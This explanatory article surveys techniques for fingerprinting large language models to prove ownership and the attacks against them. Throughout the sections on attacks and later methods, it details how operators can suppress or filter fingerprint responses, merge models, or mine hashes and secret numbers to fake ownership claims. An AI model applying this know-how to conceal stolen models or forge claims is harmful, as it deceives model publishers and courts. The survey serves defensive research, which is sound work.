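- *Sentence verification* lets every model write a full reply. Each model then votes for whichever of the others' replies has the lowest perplexity, and the strange fingerprint response usually loses.

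Token filtering had a 100% attack success rate against Instructional Fingerprinting on all six models tested. Sentence verification averaged 98%, with failures only on Mistral 7B, but it was less effective when all three models used the same fingerprinting method. A standard ensemble without the filter had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, so combining models does not reliably hide the fingerprint by itself.

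Average accuracy on six benchmarks generally rose above that of the fingerprinted model alone, but the helper models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, are newer than several of the fingerprinted models, which makes the gain less impressive. The attacker also has to run three models for every query. Nasery and colleagues exclude attackers who already have another model of the same quality, since they would have little reason to steal one. The ensemble attack makes most sense when the stolen model adds an ability that the others lack.

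Merging combines models permanently by averaging their weights, with no further training. In the simplest form, called task arithmetic, two models A and B that were both fine-tuned from the same base are merged as

merged = base + α(A − base) + (1 − α)(B − base)

where α is A's share. If A carries the fingerprint, the merged model keeps only a fraction α of the weight changes that created it. Whether that is enough to produce the response is a matter for experiment, and the experiments disagree. These are the results for equal shares, where α is 0.5:

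| Test | Fingerprinted model | Fingerprint success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B Chat | 75% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | WizardMath 7B | 0% to 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B | 0% |
| Fu and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 100% |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 0% |

Cong, He and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable results for the fingerprint in *Have You Merged My Model?*. They merged a fingerprinted chat model with WizardMath, a mathematics model, and called the result high quality if it kept at least 70% of the chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and 70% of WizardMath's mathematics score. The fingerprint worked perfectly in every merged model that met this standard. When the models were merged by task arithmetic, it disappeared if the chat model's share was 30% or less, but most of the refusals had also gone by then. A thief who didn't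 want the refusals might not mind losing them.

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MergePrint*, reached the opposite conclusion with the same two models. They put the fingerprint in WizardMath instead, and it nearly disappeared when WizardMath made up 50% or less of the merged model, even when the merged model performed well. Their stricter check could explain part of the difference. They sampled replies at random and required each to begin with the fingerprint response, while Cong and colleagues accepted ハリネズミ anywhere in the reply.

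The Qwen result is odd because the fingerprint survived at shares of 40% and 60% and failed only at 50%. Neither an attacker nor a publisher could be sure whether merging would remove the fingerprint.

### What publishers can do, and what remains untested

Searching for a keyword is the easiest defence because it changes only the check. It forces the attacker to interfere more, but a looser match is weaker evidence because an unrelated model is more likely to pass by chance. The publisher could also give each key a different response, so that finding one response would not expose the rest.

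Other defences require a new design. Nasery and colleagues recommend keys that look like ordinary questions, responses that do not stand out in the model's probabilities, checks that do not rely on verbatim recall, and fingerprints that are independent of one another. Instructional Fingerprinting in its usual form meets none of these recommendations. Some newer methods drop the fixed string. *KinGuard* checks how closely a model's text resembles private stories, and *ForgetMark* uses probabilities. *iSeal* (2025) was designed to withstand both deliberate unlearning and altered responses.

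None of these attack studies tested the F-Adapter variant. Altering the API's answers would not affect it, because the check uses the suspect's embedding table. The *MEraser* training should not affect it either, since that training changed only parts of the attention layers. Merging alters the embeddings, but its effect on this variant is unknown. An attacker can also avoid the check by keeping the weights private.

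The attacks on this method used models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Nasery and colleagues mainly studied chat models, not models that use tools or reason at length before answering. They also allowed the publisher only one reply of up to 24 tokens per key, so a more persistent publisher might catch some responses their test missed. However, larger models may favour the attacker, since they lost less performance in these tests when the operator suppressed likely tokens.

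## What do later fingerprinting methods do differently?

Each later method fixes one weakness of the 2024 design but leaves others. Chain & Hash makes false ownership claims harder, Perinucleus sampling lets a publisher hide thousands of fingerprints in one model, and a method from ETH Zurich replaces the exact string with a statistical signal. The ETH Zurich method has resisted attacks best, but it somewhat lowers the quality of the model's answers on one subject or in one language.

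### False ownership claims

A publisher can falsely claim someone else's model, although attack studies usually assume that the publisher is honest and the model holder is dishonest. Almost any model answers "2 + 2 =" with "4", so a publisher who chose that pair as a fingerprint would find it in almost any model. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues admit that such a claim would be hard to refute, and they want a third party to reject generic keys.

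The F-Adapter allows a different kind of cheating, in which a rival claims a model that another company made. After the company releases the model, the rival can train a new F-Adapter on it until the rival's own key produces ハリネズミ. Because F-Adapters are private, the rival can pretend that this one is old. The training also changes the model's embeddings, but the rival can say that the company caused the difference by fine-tuning the rival's model.

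Xu and colleagues therefore propose a trusted registry, where publishers deposit their keys and F-Adapters when they release a model. The rival would then have to use the F-Adapter it had registered, which should not work on an unrelated model. When the researchers applied LLaMA2's F-Adapter to the embeddings of another model, GPT-J, the fingerprint response did not appear. But anyone who stole an F-Adapter from the registry could use it to search for the keys. Xu and colleagues also concede that setting up a fair and transparent third party is often harder than the check itself.

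Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, tried to remove the need for a third party. Their publisher writes ten keys and a list of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function then assigns a response to each key qᵢ:

response number = last byte of SHA-256(qᵢ, all ten keys, all 256 responses)

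SHA-256 turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without computing it. The last byte of that number, a value from 0 to 255, selects the response. Changing one word in one key reassigns the responses for all ten keys, so a claimant cannot simply observe a model's answers and then write down responses that match. Anyone can check the assignments by repeating the calculation.

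The publisher claims a model if at least two of its ten replies begin with their assigned responses. Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any one key, which gives a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000.

That rate applies to a claimant who tries one set of keys, but a dishonest claimant can try many. Suppose the claimant finds 20 questions that someone else's model already answers with words from the list. The claimant can choose ten of them in 184,756 ways, and each choice produces new assignments. Each key then has a 1 in 256 chance of matching, so about one set in 1,500 contains at least two matches. A computer could find a passing set in seconds, without training anything. The paper's security argument concerns the negligible chance of guessing all ten responses, but the check requires only two. Requiring more matches would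 make the search much harder, as would requiring proof that the claimant fixed the keys before the other model came out.

Russinovich and colleagues settle disputes by looking at the earliest public version of a model. If a thief adds a new fingerprint to a stolen copy, the copy contains both fingerprints, but the original release contains only the owner's. This rule does not help against keys found by searching, because those work on the original release too.

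Chain & Hash also trains the model to give its fingerprint responses under many different system prompts. When the keys were random tokens, the probability of the right response stayed above 99% under all seven prompts tested, including an instruction to talk like a pirate. When the keys were natural questions, that probability averaged 82.8%. Fingerprints remained detectable after fine-tuning in every setting, although in the worst case the publisher would have needed 270 attempts to be 99% sure of getting two correct answers.

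Training for this robustness takes longer than training the 2024 fingerprint, which took under a minute. On eight A100 processors, Chain & Hash took about eight minutes for the Llama 3 8B base model. For the instruction-tuned version with random keys, three runs took between 71 minutes and just over ten hours. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but the base model's mathematics score fell by 6.2% with natural keys.

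Chain & Hash still relies on exact strings. An attack by Nasery and colleagues made every check fail when the reply had to begin with the expected response, as Chain & Hash requires. When the response could appear anywhere in the reply, 95% of checks still failed, and the model lost less than 6% of its performance.

### Thousands of ordinary-looking keys

Proving a claim can mean revealing a key, which anyone can then block, so a publisher with ten keys may run out. Keys written as natural sentences are harder to notice than gibberish, but pairing them with random responses noticeably reduced a model's performance once it held more than 256 fingerprints.

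Nasery and colleagues solved much of this problem with Perinucleus sampling, which pairs natural keys with plausible but uncommon responses:

1. A language model writes a key, such as "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role".
2. The model that will carry the fingerprint ranks every possible next token by probability.
3. The publisher sets aside the most probable tokens, stopping when their combined probability reaches 80%. This group is the "nucleus".
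4. The publisher picks one of the next three tokens at random as the fingerprint response.

In this example the response begins "as enzymes in the body", though "in" would be a more obvious first word than "as". Before fingerprint training, the chosen tokens had an average probability of 1.4%, which is low but far higher than for a token drawn from the whole vocabulary. The model therefore has to change less to learn the pair.

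To protect ordinary performance, the researchers also pull the weights back towards the original model after each training step and add text generated by the original model to the training data. With 1,024 fingerprints, these measures raised the average benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but lowered the share of fingerprints that survived fine-tuning from 97.1% to 77%.

"Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models" puts 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in performance. In a model with 8,192 fingerprints, over 60% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, which leaves the publisher with about 5,000.

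An unrelated model will sometimes choose the same response, precisely because the response is plausible. But the publisher picked it at random from k candidates, so the chance of a match is at most 1/k. Among M fingerprints, an unrelated model should therefore match at most M/k on average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random events, limits the probability that it reaches m matches or more:

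false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

For M = 100 and k = 3, the expected number of matches is at most 33.3. If the publisher requires m = 60, the bound is exp(−14.2), or about 7 in 10 million.

The same formula shows why more fingerprints help. With k = 3, these are the matches needed to bring the bound below 1 in 1,000:

| Fingerprints tested | Matches needed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
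| 100 | 52 | 52% |
| 1,024 | 401 | 39% |
| 8,192 | 2,899 | 35% |

A publisher with ten fingerprints needs all of them to survive, while one with thousands can lose well over half. The required share never falls below a third, because an unrelated model might match that many. A larger k lowers this minimum, and values up to about 10 reduce performance only slightly.

The bound assumes that the publisher chose randomly and independently and kept the choices secret. It fails if a dishonest publisher looks at a rival's model and then picks responses to match. To guard against this, Nasery and colleagues suggest deriving each choice from a hash of the key and a secret value, similar to the safeguard in Chain & Hash.

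Many fingerprints also help when a publisher gives separate copies of a model to several companies and wants to know which company leaked its copy. If every copy has its own fingerprints, companies that collude can send each query to all their copies and refuse to answer whenever the replies differ. Nasery and colleagues instead assign each fingerprint to a random subset of the copies, so that any small group of companies shares some. The colluders' copies give the same reply to the keys of those shared fingerprints, so the companies can't tell that they are being tested.

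In simulations with groups of three colluders among 2,048 copies, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving each fingerprint. Detection was almost perfect once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy. With 2,048 fingerprints, any three copies share about 29 on average. The method guarantees finding one member of the group but not the others, and the number of fingerprints needed rises steeply with the number of colluders. Large groups are unlikely, though, because colluders have to run every query on every member's model.

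Perinucleus fingerprints did worse in tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, who implanted 1,024 of them in each of three models. Nearly every kind of fine-tuning they tried made the check fail, as did storing the weights of Qwen2.5 3B in 4 bits. But their version was much easier to break than the original, because it used long responses and required the complete reply to match, whereas the original experiments checked one token.

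Russinovich and colleagues found that system prompts such as the pirate instruction cut the success rate from 100% to below 10%. Implanting the fingerprints in the model's chat format raised it to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably in ordinary use. Deliberate attacks remain the larger problem. In their attack study, Nasery and colleagues hid all the fingerprints they tested by suppressing likely tokens, even when they searched the whole reply. This reduced the model's performance by less than 5%.

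### A watermark instead of a string

Gloaguen and colleagues train the model to watermark its answers in a chosen subject or language, such as French, rather than to give a fixed response. In those answers, the model uses "green" tokens more often than it otherwise would. A secret number and the preceding token determine which quarter of the vocabulary is green.

A frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher during training. The model learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities, with the green tokens boosted on French text and no changes on other text.

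To check a suspect, the publisher asks 1,000 ordinary French questions, joins the replies and counts the green tokens. Leaving out a correction for uneven variance, the test statistic is

z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

where g is the green share and n is the number of tokens. An unwatermarked model should score near zero, and the publisher claims a model above about 3.1, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

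The method is robust because it joins the replies. If fine-tuning has weakened the watermark until only 27% of tokens are green, a single reply of 200 tokens gives a z of 0.65, which proves nothing, but 10,000 tokens of joined replies with the same green share give a z of 4.6. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that a full check costs about $0.20 at GPT-5 prices.

On all three models, the fingerprint survived all 25 common changes and all five attacks aimed at this method. These included pruning half the weights, fine-tuning on French conversations, and translating replies into Chinese and back. It even survived an instruction to answer only in English, because French questions still produced a weak watermark in the English replies.

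The cost shows in the model's French. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate answers from 0 to 10 and also ran a set of French benchmarks:

| Model | Rating before | Rating after | Benchmark before | Benchmark after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.10 | 3.18 | 48% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.47 | 5.12 | 59% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.90 | 4.82 | 64% | 63% |

The models kept most of their knowledge but wrote noticeably worse answers, particularly in French. Ratings in English and mathematics hardly changed. A weaker watermark does less damage but takes more questions to detect.

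Nasery and colleagues attacked an earlier version of the method, which watermarked answers about health. They prompted the model with common English words and found the watermark in about 35% of the resulting texts, so it had leaked beyond health. They used the leaked watermark to estimate which tokens were green after common words, then made those tokens less likely. The attack succeeded on 65% of replies, while the model kept 92% of its performance.

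The 65% is the share of individual replies that no longer showed the watermark at the 1% level when Nasery and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion parameters, not the rate at which the publisher's check would fail. In 1,000 replies, about 350 would still test positive, where an unwatermarked model should give about ten, so a check that pooled the replies would probably still succeed. Nasery and colleagues agree that more queries would strengthen the check, but they warn that an operator might then work out the subject and block it.

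Gloaguen and colleagues have since revised their paper, but none of its five targeted attacks estimates the green tokens this way. The closest is a paraphraser that other researchers built to remove this type of watermark. It greatly weakened the signal, yet the check still succeeded after about 50 questions. The revised paper reports that the watermark is detectable only in the chosen domain. If so, an attacker would have less leaked text to learn from, but only repeating the attack on the new version would show whether it still works.

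The method does not prevent false ownership claims. Anyone can train a watermark into a copy of someone else's open model. A claimant could also try thousands of secret numbers on a model's existing replies until one passed by luck, so the 1 in 1,000 rate holds only if the number was fixed in advance. Gloaguen and colleagues expect a legal claim to need other evidence, such as training data records, computing logs or electricity bills.

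### Fingerprints that need no training

An intrinsic fingerprint is an identifying feature that a model already has. Using one does not harm the model, and the publisher can look for it after release. Some methods compare weights or internal activations, which requires white-box access. Others train a classifier to recognise a model from the style of its answers, but Nasery and colleagues point out that these classifiers can distinguish only among a fixed set of models, while new models keep appearing.

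A third approach searches for an input that makes one model behave oddly. ProFLingo looks for a string of tokens that makes the publisher's model give wrong answers to common-knowledge questions, such as that the sun rises in the north. RoFL starts with random tokens, records the model's reply, and adjusts the input until the model and several fine-tuned versions of it give that reply. The publisher needs the weights of its own model for the search but only API access to check a suspect model.

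These searches produce gibberish, and the perplexity filter from the attack study blocked essentially all ProFLingo and RoFL inputs.

Spoofing is also easier than with an implanted fingerprint. Someone who wants to claim another company's open model can run the same search on its weights and present the result as an old fingerprint, without changing the model. The hash from Chain & Hash would be hard to combine with this search, because every change to the input would also change the response it had to produce. The claimant would instead have to show that the input existed before the other company released its model, for instance by depositing it with a registry like the one Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024.
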